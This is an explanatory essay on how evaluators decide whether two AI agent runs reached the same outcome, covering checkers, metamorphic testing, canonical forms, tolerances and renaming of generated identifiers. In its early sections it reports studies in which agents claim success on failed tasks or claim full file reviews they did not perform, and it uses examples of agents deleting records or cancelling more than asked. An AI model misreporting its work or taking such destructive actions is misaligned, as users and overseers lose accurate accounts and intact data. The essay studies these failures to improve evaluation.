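# When two final states count as the same outcome: equivalence classes for agent tasks

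## Agent tasks, final states and the need to compare them

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to read and change things outside the conversation, such as files, calendars and customer records. Developers test agents on set tasks, usually in a sandbox, which is a sealed-off copy of a working environment where mistakes do no harm. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) describes such a task as a list of four things, (d, S₀, T, v). Here d is the instruction, in ordinary language, and S₀ is the starting state of the environment. T is the set of tools, some of which only read (list a folder, look up an order) while others write (move a file, issue a refund). The checker, v, is a program that takes the starting and final states and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

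A run is one attempt at the task. Its final state is everything the environment holds when the checker scores the run, which means files, database records, settings and messages. Engineers have not settled on names for these. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, uses "trial" for the run, "grader" for the checker and "outcome" for the final state.

Suppose a folder called inbox/ holds four invoices. Three are dated 2026 and are for 120.00, 80.00 and 50.50; the fourth is dated 2025. An agent must move the 2026 invoices to archive/2026/ and add their total to a file called totals.csv. If it does this carefully, the 2025 invoice stays unchanged in inbox/, the other three are in archive/2026/ with their contents unchanged, totals.csv has one new line with the figure 250.50, and nothing else has changed. We call this result state A. Even for this small task, the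 checker needs the starting state as well as the final one, because a file in inbox/ at the end could be the original 2025 invoice or a blank file with the same name.

### Why the checker reads the state

The usual objection to grading a run by the agent's closing message, though this would be the quickest method, is that the message may be false. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the grade depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

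Agents often claim success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service tasks by models from eight families and sorted the failures by what the agent told the customer at the end. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but in 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The paper also examined AppWorld, a benchmark built from everyday apps for email, shopping and payments, where some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, all by older models such as GPT-4o, 1,425 recorded "success".

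Having a second language model judge the transcript does not fix the method. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each on the customer-service runs, and also gave judges the full task specification. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, because the judges took confident closing language as evidence that the work was finished. Those judges date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better, but newer agents still report their own work poorly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files small enough for each model to take in whole. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

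Comparing the agent's actions one by one with a model solution is also a poor shortcut, because correct runs can differ in their steps. An agent filing invoices may open them singly or search all four at once, and it may write the total before or after moving anything. *EnvFactory* (2026), which deals with training tool-using agents, notes that the order of independent read-only calls is arbitrary. *DynSTEER* (2026) objects that matching against a single reference path penalises legitimate strategies.

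Khatchadourian (2026) measured this in *Replayable Financial Agents*. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 synthetic data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. So in at least 58% of the cases, comparing the tool sequences would have shown a difference even though the decision was the same. The tool calls can still matter, though. For a trade record with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that passes a problem to a human. If such a call leaves a ticket in somebody's queue, the ticket is part of the final state, and a checker can find it there.

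τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, settled on the state. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the rule, a run solves the task if it ends in a world state equivalent to a target state, which comes from a reference sequence of tool calls. The agent may get there by any other route. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies the idea to 507 business cases: its checker compares the final records with a "golden" state for each case, and also looks for duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

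Checking the final state can miss some of what an agent did. Reading a file, for example, may leave no trace there, so Smyth and colleagues had to work from transcripts. Still, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did or on the route it took. The check also leaves open what "equivalent" means.

### When nobody can write the answer down

A test oracle is the part of a software test that decides whether a result is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that correct, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. The oracle problem is that for most real programs nobody has the answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

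State A is an oracle, and it was easy to produce because there were only four invoices. If the inbox held 4,000, some of them credit notes and some with two dates, someone would have to do the whole job by hand to produce the reference state.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can easily tell whether the answer is right. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. So the tester runs the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester still does not know the true distance. Matching distances don't prove that the program is correct,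 since both may be wrong in the same way.

The rule that links the two runs is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system under test. Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_o. For the route finder, R_i is "same network, endpoints swapped" and R_o is "equal distance". *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps: choose a source input, transform it into a follow-up input, run the system on both, and check the relation.

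With an agent, the two executions are a source run on the original task and a follow-up run on a changed version. If the tester rewords the instruction about the invoices or lists the inbox in another order, the outcome should stay the same. If the tester adds another 2026 invoice, for 10.00, the archive should contain one more file and the total should be 10.00 higher. A tester can apply either rule to an inbox of 4,000 items without knowing the correct total. Gupta, who tests agents with reworded instructions, asks for equivalent end states rather than matching text.

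The test result now depends on R_o. In their route example, Chen and colleagues noted that the swapped query must return the same distance, but the "path may not be the same", because two routes can tie for shortest. They thus treated the distance as the outcome and the path as something a tester should ignore. If they had required the same path, a correct program could have failed on any network with a tie.

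A badly chosen relation wastes a lot of time. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and examined 937 reported violations by hand. Only about 60% were real faults. They attributed most of the false alarms to the method's limits when applied to natural language. Files and database rows are easier to compare than sentences, but some of the difficulty remains.

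### Too strict and too loose

The strictest reading of "same outcome" requires the final state to match a stored copy of state A byte for byte. This test fails almost at once for the invoices, because a typical file system records when each folder last changed, so an agent that issues identical commands a minute later leaves different bytes. Even without timestamps, programs can write the same data in different ways. *Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026) treats two files in JSON, a common data format, as equivalent when they differ only in the order of an object's fields. Some applications even store a change when the agent looks at something, so *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of computer-use tasks, has to mask fields such as "lastViewedAt".

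At the other extreme, a checker could look only for 250.50 in totals.csv. Here is how the two rules treat some possible results.

| What the run left behind | Acceptable to the office? | Byte equality with A | Total only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same files and figures as A, written a minute later | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| As A, with a blank line at the end of totals.csv | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Correct total, but the 2025 invoice moved as well | No | Fail | Pass |
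| Correct total, but the three invoices deleted instead of moved | No | Fail | Pass |
| Total of 200.00, because the agent overlooked one invoice | No | Fail | Fail |

Byte equality correctly rejects the three bad results, but only because it rejects every result. Checking the total catches the arithmetic mistake but misses the destroyed invoices, which would matter much more to the office.

A false difference occurs when a comparison reports two equivalent outcomes as different, for example by failing a correct run because of a blank line. A false match occurs when a comparison reports two different outcomes as the same, for example by missing the deleted invoices.

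Both errors appear in published benchmarks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92. Some of the wrong verdicts were failures over punctuation or over stored fields unrelated to the request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error, in which an agent cancels one meeting, as the user asked, but then also cancels the whole series. A check on the requested meeting alone passes the run.

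A run can pass wrongly without a false match if the benchmark specifies the wrong expected state. In one task that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. This left the database unchanged, which was also the expected state, so the run passed.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that a strict comparison can reject a repeat that makes the same database changes as the original, even when the agent's choices do not vary. Liu and Lu took 71 failed AppWorld runs, recorded with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, rebuilt the starting states and executed the recorded code again unchanged. They counted a repeat as faithful only if it gave the same printed output, byte-identical records of the database changes and the same test verdict. Of the 71 repeats, 42 qualified.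 In 25 of the 29 rejections, the printed text differed in the expiry times of login tokens. When Liu and Lu let the code run to the end, 24 of those 25 matched the original in both database changes and verdict, and they could not settle the remaining case.

In the remaining four rejections, by contrast, the printed output and verdict matched, but rows in the phone app's database differed. The differences included password-reset codes. Comparing only the verdicts would have counted all four as matches. Whether those matches would be false depends on whether a different reset code counts as a different outcome, and someone has to decide this for the task before comparing anything.

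## Equivalence of outcomes and how it differs from passing a test

Deciding whether a new reset code matters is part of sorting all possible final states into groups, called outcome classes, so that two states in the same class count as the same outcome. Every state must belong to exactly one class, so the relation "is the same outcome as", written ~, must be reflexive (s ~ s for every state s), symmetric (if s ~ t, then t ~ s), and transitive (if s ~ t and t ~ u, then s ~ u).

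A relation that meets all three conditions is an equivalence relation, and it always partitions the states into non-overlapping classes that together cover every state. The class of a state is the set of all states equivalent to it. By reflexivity, each state belongs to its own class, so the classes cover every state. If the class of s and the class of t share some state u, then s ~ u and u ~ t, so s ~ t and the two classes are the same.

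Nobody checks these conditions pair by pair. The standard construction is to choose an abstraction function f, which takes a state and returns only the details that matter for the task, and to define s ~ t as f(s) = f(t). The three conditions then hold automatically, because equality has them. For the invoices, f could return the files in each folder with their contents, plus the figures in totals.csv, and leave out the times at which the folders changed. (A canonical form, the subject of the next section, is one such f.)

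*EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites while the user's situation changes, has such a function, N, for its shopping tasks. N keeps the selected products, their quantities and any required fields, ignores display order, and converts package sizes to the units in the request. A cart that lists the tortillas before the spread therefore has the same value of N as one that lists them after it.

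### Finer and coarser relations

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls one abstraction finer than another if all states equivalent under the first are also equivalent under the second. The coarsest relation puts all states in one class, and the finest, byte equality, puts each state in its own. *One Success Isn't Reliability* comes close to byte equality for databases, since its checker compares hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. If the records are hashed unchanged, any difference in the data will almost certainly change the hash.

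Making a relation coarser merges classes and never splits them, so it can remove false differences and add false matches, but not the reverse. Most comparisons don't fit on this single scale from finer to coarser. For example, a rule that compares totals.csv byte for byte and ignores the folders is too strict about a blank line and far too loose about deleted invoices, so making it only coarser or only finer won't fix it. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the overwhelming majority of abstractions may not be comparable under an ordering based on refinement.

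Testers often combine simple relations into a new one, and it matters whether they join them with "and" or "or". Suppose one relation holds when two states have the same files in the same folders, and another when they have the same figure in totals.csv. Requiring both gives their intersection, which is also an equivalence relation. If s and t agree on folders and on the figure, and t and u do too, then so do s and u. The function f for this new relation returns the pair (folders, figure).

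Requiring only one of them gives the union, which may not be transitive. Let A be the correct state from before, with the right folders and a total of 250.50. Let B have the right folders but a total of 200.00, and let C have the same total as B but with the 2025 invoice in the archive as well. A matches B on folders and B matches C on the total, but A and C match on neither. This is easy to do by accident because exceptions are often written with "or", such as counting two runs as the same if their records match or their confirmation messages do. Changing what f returns is a safer way to loosen a comparison.

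### Acceptable, same outcome, same verdict

A test checks whether the final state of one run is acceptable, while outcome equivalence compares the final states of two runs and applies even when both failed. Comparing only the two runs' verdicts is much less informative, because the verdict v is an abstraction function with only two values. "Same verdict" is therefore an equivalence relation with at most two classes, pass and fail.

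The three can differ. Suppose the office would also accept the 2026 invoices in a single zip file in archive/2026/, and the checker is correct.

| One run | Another run | Acceptable? | Same outcome? | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | As A, with a blank line at the end of totals.csv | Both | Yes | Yes |
| State A | As A, but with the invoices in a zip file | Both | No | Yes |
| Three invoices deleted | Nothing changed | Neither | No | Yes |
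| Three invoices deleted | The same three deleted, a minute later | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| State A | As A, but with a total of 200.00 | Only the first | No | No |

The table omits the case where two states count as the same outcome but get different verdicts. This should never occur. If s ~ t, then v(s) should equal v(t), so the acceptable set should consist of whole outcome classes. If a tester finds a pair that breaks this rule, either the relation is too coarse for the task or the checker is wrong.

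*EgoUseBench* satisfies the rule by construction, because it defines success through N. Where x is the final state and G is the set of verified goals,

Success(x) = 1 if N(x) = N(g) for some g in G, and 0 otherwise.

Each distinct N(g) identifies one acceptable class, and a task may have several (discussed in a later section). Because τ-bench has a single target state for each task, two passing runs of a task have the same outcome by definition, but two failing runs may have entirely different outcomes.

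Published definitions sometimes mix up equivalent end states with equal verdicts. Gupta asks for equivalent end states, but for most cases writes the condition as v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀), where S_f and S′_f are the final states of the source run and the follow-up run. This only requires both runs to get the same verdict. If the source run deletes the invoices and the follow-up run does nothing, both sides are 0 and the condition holds. This doesn't undermine Gupta's main results, which are pass rates (96.9% on the original instructions and 88.1% at the strongest level of rewording tested), but it would matter to anyone who used the formula to look for inconsistent behaviour.

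*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency, but also from verdicts. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that pass, and compute (2p − 1)². Ten passes out of ten give 1, five give 0, and none gives 1 again. This is partly deliberate, since they want to measure reliability separately from success. But an agent that fails by deleting the invoices in five runs and by doing nothing in the other five also scores 1, though its user can't predict what will be in the folder. Some of their twelve metrics measure variation in the agent's actions and the severity of harm, but none compares two final states directly.

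*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) criticizes an existing measure of model similarity for the same flaw. The measure gives the highest possible score to two models that are always wrong but in different ways.

The number of classes matters in another way when nobody has the right answer and testers have to rely on agreement. Engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to one specification and a voting program picks the answer on which most of them agree. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, pointed out that earlier models had equated agreement with correctness. If only two answers are possible, "all incorrect responses must agree". They assumed that each program is right with probability p, that programs fail independently,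 and that the r − 1 wrong answers are equally likely. If all n programs then give the same answer, it is correct with probability

1 / (1 + (r − 1)(q/p)ⁿ), where q = (1 − p)/(r − 1).

If three programs are each right 40% of the time and all give the same answer, the formula gives a 23% chance that they are right when there are two possible answers, and 96% when there are ten. As more programs agree, the chance that the majority answer is correct approaches certainty only if p, each program's chance of being right, is greater than 1/r, where r is the number of possible answers.

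The 96% is too optimistic for agents, because repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes and so aren't independent. McAllister and colleagues themselves warned that a prominent fault can lead many programs to the same wrong answer. Still, agreement on a detailed outcome is better evidence than agreement on an outcome with only two possible values.

### Why closeness is not equivalence

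The invoice amounts are exact, so 250.50 should match only 250.50. But if some invoices are in a foreign currency and the office accepts small rounding errors in the conversion, a tester might allow a tolerance of 0.05. Then 250.50 matches 250.54, and 250.54 matches 250.58, but 250.50 doesn't match 250.58 because they differ by 0.08. The rule is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, so it doesn't give a partition. The amount 250.54 would have to be in the same class as both 250.50 and 250.58, which have to be in different classes.

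Tsarev, Durmuş and colleagues (2018), in *Application of majority voting and consensus voting algorithms in N-version software*, call this a tolerance relation. In their example, five programs return 1.5531, 1.5533, 1.5544, 1.5546 and 1.5537, with a tolerance of 0.0005. The first value matches the second and the second matches the fifth, but the first and fifth don't match because they are 0.0006 apart. They fix this by putting all values linked by a chain of matches in the same class. This produces one class of three values and one of two, and the voting program can pick the larger class.

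The classes now depend on which runs are in the batch. Without 1.5533, the values 1.5531 and 1.5537 would be in different classes. If a sixth program returned 1.5540, all six values would form one class, with a spread three times the tolerance. This is a serious drawback for comparing agents, because adding a third run could change whether two runs count as the same outcome.

Rounding avoids the problem that approximate similarity isn't transitive. Abel (2022), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, applies it to agents that learn from rewards, where two situations count as similar if each available action is worth about the same in both. Abel divides the range of values into buckets of width d and treats two situations as equivalent if, for every action, their values fall in the same bucket. Being in the same bucket is transitive, so this produces a partition.

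Rounding can separate close values that fall on either side of a bucket's edge. If the tester rounds totals to the nearest 0.10, then 250.54 becomes 250.5 and 250.56 becomes 250.6, so two totals that differ by 0.02 count as different. But 250.46 and 250.54, which are 0.08 apart, both become 250.5 and count as the same. The splits multiply when a state contains several rounded numbers. Abel shows that buckets as wide as the original tolerance can split a cluster of similar situations in two for each action, giving up to 2ᵏ pieces for k actions. By the same reasoning, a tester who rounds four numbers, such as three converted amounts and their total, could see a single cluster of outcomes with only harmless differences reported as sixteen separate outcomes.

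Rounding in the checker also doesn't help if the task itself contains a threshold, because the agent has already acted on its own total. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that nobody can guarantee that programs will make the same decisions when they base them on comparisons of finite-precision results, so correct programs may produce completely different outputs. Suppose the office requires a manager's approval for any total above 250.50. An agent that calculates 250.50 files the invoices, and one that calculates 250.51 sends a message and waits. Their final states differ by a message and three file locations. Rounding the total won't remove those differences, so someone has to decide whether both states are acceptable.

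Another remedy is to compare every run with one fixed reference. In *PEP 485*, the proposal that gave Python its function for approximate equality, Barker (2015) distinguishes between asking whether two numbers are close to each other and asking whether a result is within some percentage of a known value. The second test depends on which number is the reference, since 9 is within 10% of 10 but 10 is not within 10% of 9. Python's function scales its tolerance to the larger number so that the order doesn't matter, but Barker considers the second test more appropriate when there is a known value.

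With 250.50 as the known value and a tolerance of 0.05, the totals 250.46 and 250.54 both pass and 250.58 fails. The test never compares the runs with one another, so it does not need transitivity, but it also decides only whether a total is acceptable. It also needs a correct reference, which is missing in an inbox of 4,000 items. A tester can use the source run instead, but then the result depends on that run's total. Follow-up totals of 250.50 and 250.58 both match a source total of 250.54, but 250.58 does not match a source total of 250.50.

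The last option is to keep the tolerance and state that the relation isn't transitive. The tester then reports how many pairs of runs match and does not claim to have counted distinct outcomes. Checking every pair among twenty runs takes 190 comparisons, whereas an abstraction function needs only twenty calculations. Each follow-up run also has to be compared with the source run, not with the previous follow-up, because small permitted changes can add up to a large one. With only one source run and one follow-up run, a tolerance causes no problem. Rounding can separate nearly equal values that fall on either side of a boundary, so it is mainly useful when someone wants to sort many runs into classes.

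### The task and the starting state

Whether two final states are equivalent depends on the task. *EgoUseBench* correctly ignores display order when the task is to fill a cart. If the task were to sort a list by price, ignoring order would discard the entire result.

The equivalence relation also depends on the starting state. Suppose an agent is told to move the oldest invoice from inbox/ to archive/, and at the end the 2025 invoice is in archive/ and the three 2026 invoices are in inbox/. If all four started in inbox/, the agent succeeded. If the 2025 invoice was already in archive/, the final state is what doing nothing would produce, and the agent should have moved one of the 2026 invoices. The final folders are identical in both cases, so a function of the final state alone can't distinguish them. The function needs both the starting state s₀ and the final state s, as f(s₀, s), and might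 return the changes between them.

In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had two DeepSeek models write checkers for tasks in web services, then tested the unchanged code on runs that began from different starting states. One task was to assign an item called Plot B3 to Rashida while preserving its initial status. That status was "Active" in the starting state the models wrote the code for, and one checker hard-coded "Active" as the correct final status. When the item started as "Dormant", this checker rejected a run that correctly left it dormant and accepted a run that wrongly changed it to "Active". Another checker by the same model compared the final status with the starting one and judged all four test cases correctly.

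Of 192 checkers, 172 judged every main test case correctly from the original starting state, and 164 did so after a change that affected the task. Changes to unrelated data altered no verdicts. The drop from 172 to 164 is small, but this kind of failure is hard to notice, because a checker that relies on a detail of its starting state can judge every case correctly until that detail changes.

### One-way relations

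Equivalence is symmetric, so it is the wrong relation to check when the tester expects the follow-up outcome to be at least as good as the source outcome. Suppose the source run on the 4,000-item inbox misses 30 invoices. The tester then adds a note explaining how to treat credit notes, and the follow-up run misses only 5 of those 30 and no others. The two outcomes are correctly classed as different, but a tester who treats every difference as a fault will log the improvement as a bug.

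"At least as good as" is a preorder, meaning that it is reflexive and transitive, but it is not symmetric. For the invoices, it could mean that every invoice filed correctly in the source run is also filed correctly in the follow-up run. Rabanser and colleagues use the same idea in their robustness scores, which divide the success rate under altered conditions by the original rate. They cap the result at 1, so an agent is not penalized for doing better under the altered conditions.

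*Δτ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents as their tools change, uses a one-way rule to score tasks. It lists the database records that the agent inserted, updated or deleted, and passes the run if these changes cover all the required ones. It doesn't check whether the required changes also cover everything the agent did, so it would pass a run that files the three invoices correctly, as in state A, but also moves the 2025 invoice. The office would not accept that run. A run that covers the required changes is at least as good as the required outcome only if its extra changes are harmless, and a checker needs a separate rule to establish that.

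A one-way relation can also leave two runs unranked. If one run files the first and second invoices and another files the second and third, neither has done everything the other did. Ranking runs by the number of invoices filed would make every pair comparable, and these two would tie. "Ties with" is then an equivalence relation, but a coarse one, because it treats these two runs as equivalent even though they left different invoices in the inbox.

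## Removing incidental differences: order, whitespace, timestamps and identifiers

The most common way to build an abstraction function for final states is to compute a canonical form, which is a standard version of a state. *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java* (Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus, 2025) defines canonicalization as converting different representations of the same data into a single, standard one. If N is a function that does this, two final states s and t count as the same outcome when N(s) = N(t). The output of N still looks like a state, with folders, tables and fields, so a person can read it and see where two runs differ.

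### State B

Suppose another agent files the invoices just as carefully as the run that produced state A. Its final state, B, has the same files and the same total. But the file system lists the archive in a different order, the modification times are later, and totals.csv has no newline character at the end. N removes these differences in steps:

1. Parse each item according to its type. The checker reads totals.csv as a table of rows and cells. A final newline only marks the end of the last row, so both files give the same table.
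2. Mask the values that the run can't control. Here the checker replaces each folder's modification time with a fixed marker, TIME.
3. Rename generated identifiers, such as record numbers. A and B have none.
4. Sort everything that has no meaningful order. The checker lists the files in each folder by name.
5. Compare the results.

| Item | State A | State B | N(A) and N(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing of archive/2026/ | acme, birch, cole | cole, acme, birch | acme, birch, cole |
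| Modification time of archive/2026/ | 10:02 | 10:09 | TIME |
| End of totals.csv | 250.50 and a newline | 250.50 | A row containing 250.50 |

If the office only reads totals.csv, nobody will notice any of these differences. N doesn't change the contents or locations of the invoices, so a run that deleted an invoice or moved the 2025 one still has a different canonical form.

### The order of the steps

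The normalization function N should satisfy N(N(s)) = N(s), so applying it to an already normalized state changes nothing. Testers rely on this when they save N(A) as a reference and later run N on both the reference and the state from a new run. Suppose N deletes one newline from the end of a file when it should delete all of them. A file that ends in two newlines keeps one after the first pass and none after the second. The saved reference has then gone through N twice, so it doesn't match a new file, identical to the original, that has gone through N once.

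The requirement also exposes steps in the wrong order. Suppose the office's software logs when an agent files each invoice. One run files acme at 10:00 and birch at 10:01, while another files birch at 10:00 and acme at 10:01. The task doesn't specify an order, so the two logs should match.

| Procedure | Log of one run | Log of the other run | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort rows, then mask times | TIME acme, TIME birch | TIME birch, TIME acme | No |
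| Mask times, then sort rows | TIME acme, TIME birch | TIME acme, TIME birch | Yes |

If the checker sorts the rows before masking the timestamps, the rows stay in time order after the times are masked. Running the same procedure again would re-sort the other run's log by invoice, violating N(N(s)) = N(s). A tester can find such bugs without knowing the correct result for any task by canonicalizing every saved state twice and comparing the results, which is a metamorphic test of the checker itself.

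Passing this test does not rule out false matches. A function that returns an empty state for every input also passes, even though it makes all outcomes the same.

### Row order in SQL results

Database developers have dealt with row order for a long time. SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* describes a program that runs the same queries, written in the database language SQL, on several database engines and compares the answers. Unless a query contains an ORDER BY clause, SQL leaves the order of the rows undefined, so two correct engines can return the same rows in different orders. The test author therefore chooses one of three modes for each query:

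- "nosort" keeps the rows in the order received. It is meant for queries that have an ORDER BY clause or return a single row.
- "rowsort" sorts the rows before comparing them.
- "valuesort" ignores the rows and sorts all the individual values.

DuckDB's *result verification* documents the same modes for testing another database engine.

The "rowsort" mode compares values as text, so it puts 9 after 10. This is harmless because the sort only has to arrange equal sets of rows in the same way. The "valuesort" mode is riskier because it can produce false matches that would be serious for an office that pays invoices. If one result has 120.00 for acme and 80.00 for birch, and another has these amounts swapped, "valuesort" reports a match because both contain the same four values.

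Keeping the order can make equivalent results look different even when the query has an ORDER BY clause. If the query sorts invoices by amount and two of them are for 80.00, either may come first. The position of missing values (NULL) also depends on the engine, since SQLite puts them at the start and PostgreSQL puts them at the end. For queries that might return missing values, the SQLite project recommends leaving out ORDER BY and using one of the sorting modes.

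The test program also has to write each value in a standard way. It prints numbers with a fractional part to three decimal places, so 250.5 and 250.50 become identical. It prints a missing value as "NULL", so a cell containing the word "NULL" would look the same as a missing value. Anyone who masks values in an agent's final state can make this mistake too. The marker should be a value the data can't contain, or the checker should store it separately from ordinary text.

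### When the same kind of difference matters

SQLite's sort mode applies to a single query rather than the whole database, because row order may be incidental for one query and essential for another. Whitespace, timestamps and identifiers may also matter for some tasks and not others.

| Difference | Incidental | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces or line breaks | In a note to a colleague | In a Makefile or a Python program |
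| Row order | In a set of archived invoices | In a ranked list of invoices to pay first |
| A different date | When a record was last updated | A payment deadline |
| A different record number | On a ticket created during the run | On an existing ticket that the agent had to close |

Whitespace can change what a file does, so a checker can't always ignore it. In a Makefile, which contains instructions for building a program, command lines must begin with a tab by default. If an agent replaces the tab with spaces, the file may look the same on the screen, but the build stops with an error. In a Python program that loops over invoices, indenting the line that saves the total to match the loop's body makes the program save after every invoice instead of once at the end. A checker that strips all spaces would treat the two versions as identical. Parsing each file according to its type avoids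 this, since a Python parser keeps the indentation that affects the program and discards spacing that doesn't. For a note to a colleague, the checker can reduce each run of spaces to one, but notes with the same meaning and different wording still won't match.

Update times and deadlines can have the same format, so a rule that masks anything resembling a date will erase the deadlines too. The checker should select fields by name instead. Some deadlines also depend on the day of the run. If the office pays 30 days after filing, an agent that files on 1 March should enter 31 March, and one that files on 2 March should enter 1 April. Masking the deadline would make these runs match, but it would also accept an agent that allowed 60 days. Subtracting the filing date from the deadline is better, because both correct runs then give 30 days and the 60-day error remains visible.

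### Renaming generated identifiers

Suppose the agent must also open a ticket for each of two problem invoices and comment on each ticket. The ticket system assigns the numbers. In one run, the tickets for the first and second invoices are 17 and 18. In another, they are 41 and 40, because the counter started higher and the agent created the tickets in the opposite order.

| Item | One run | Another run |
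|---|---|---|
| Ticket about the acme invoice | 17 | 41 |
| Ticket about the birch invoice | 18 | 40 |
| Comment "Asked for a new copy" | On 17 | On 41 |
| Comment "Pay after" the acme ticket | On 18, with the text "Pay after #17" | On 40, with the text "Pay after #41" |

These outcomes should match. Replacing every ticket number with ID would make them match, but it would also erase the connection between comments and tickets, so a run that attached both comments to the wrong tickets would match too. Renaming the tickets in numerical order would cause a false difference, because the lower number belongs to acme in one run and to birch in the other, and the checker would pair unrelated tickets.

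The problem can be solved with a natural key, a field or combination of fields that identifies a record by its meaning, such as the invoice that a ticket is about. The checker renames 17 and 41 to "ticket-acme" and 18 and 40 to "ticket-birch", including where other records refer to them. In the comments it should replace "#17" but leave "17 May" alone. It then sorts the tickets by their new names, since sorting by the old numbers would bring back the accidental order. If an agent creates two tickets about acme, the checker has to keep both, or it will hide the duplicate.

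Only identifiers created during the run need new names. Existing records have the same numbers in every run that starts from the same state, so an agent that closes ticket 5 instead of ticket 6 has made a real mistake. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) handles existing and new records separately. Its benchmark has 224 tasks in copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The checker finds updated records by matching primary keys, the unique identifiers of database rows, before and after the run. For new records, the task's author specifies the expected field values and how many records should have them, so the checker doesn't have to predict the records' numbers.

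Renaming identifiers must also preserve which ones are equal, because this can affect what a program can do. Liu and Lu reconstructed an AppWorld run with 20 login calls under two ways of handling random numbers. One reconstruction received 20 different login tokens, and the other received the same token every time. Both passed the checks on printed output, database changes and verdict. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program in each, which logged out with the current token and tried to use the earliest one to add a playlist record. The addition worked when the tokens were different. When they were the same, logging out had also cancelled the earliest token, so the service rejected the request. A checker that replaces every token with TOKEN can't distinguish these states, but one that gives each distinct token its own name (TOKEN-1, TOKEN-2 and so on) can.

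### When there is no natural key

Sometimes several new records have identical contents and differ only in their links to other records. The checker must then determine whether some pairing of the new records in one state with those in the other preserves all contents and links. This is the graph isomorphism problem. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can produce the other. Here the points are records, labelled with their contents, and the lines are the links between them.

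With k records that look alike, there are k! possible pairings, which is 2 for two records and 3,628,800 for ten. Different states can still match if each record is described only by its own contents and those of the records linked to it. Suppose an agent creates six tickets, all called "Follow up", each with a link to one other ticket. In one state the links form a single loop of six, and in another they form two loops of three. Every ticket in both states has the same title, one incoming link and one outgoing link, and so do all its neighbours, so the descriptions are identical even though the states differ.

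Most agent tasks should not need a general solution, because they create few records and those records usually have different titles, recipients or amounts. A checker can match records by natural keys and then try every pairing of the rest. If there are too many pairings to try, it should report the result as undecided, because a guess could treat different states as the same or equivalent states as different.

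### Lists of ignored fields

Many checkers skip uncontrolled values instead of replacing them. In *Agent-Diff*, each task has its own list of ignored fields, such as a record's last update time. The checker computes the state difference, and every change must either match one of the task's requirements or involve only ignored fields. Pysklo and colleagues had language models draft the tasks and told them to list fields such as update timestamps and automatically generated IDs as ignored, so that uncontrolled changes would not make a correct run fail.

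Because equivalence depends on the task, a separate list of ignored fields for each task is better than one list for the whole benchmark. But the checker misses any change that affects only ignored fields. Suppose the ticket system stores each ticket's position in a queue and shifts the others down when somebody adds a ticket. The task is to add one ticket, so the task's author ignores "position" to allow for the shift. The checker would then also miss an agent reordering the existing tickets, because that changes only their positions.

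| Change to an existing urgent ticket | Should the run pass? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system moves it down one place | Yes | Pass |
| The agent moves it to the end of the queue | No | Pass |
| The agent moves it to the end and closes it | No | Fail |
| The agent deletes it | No | Fail |

The rule detects the closed ticket because it compares the status field, and the deletion because a record is missing. It does not detect the agent that only reorders the queue, even though the office may now deal with the urgent ticket last.

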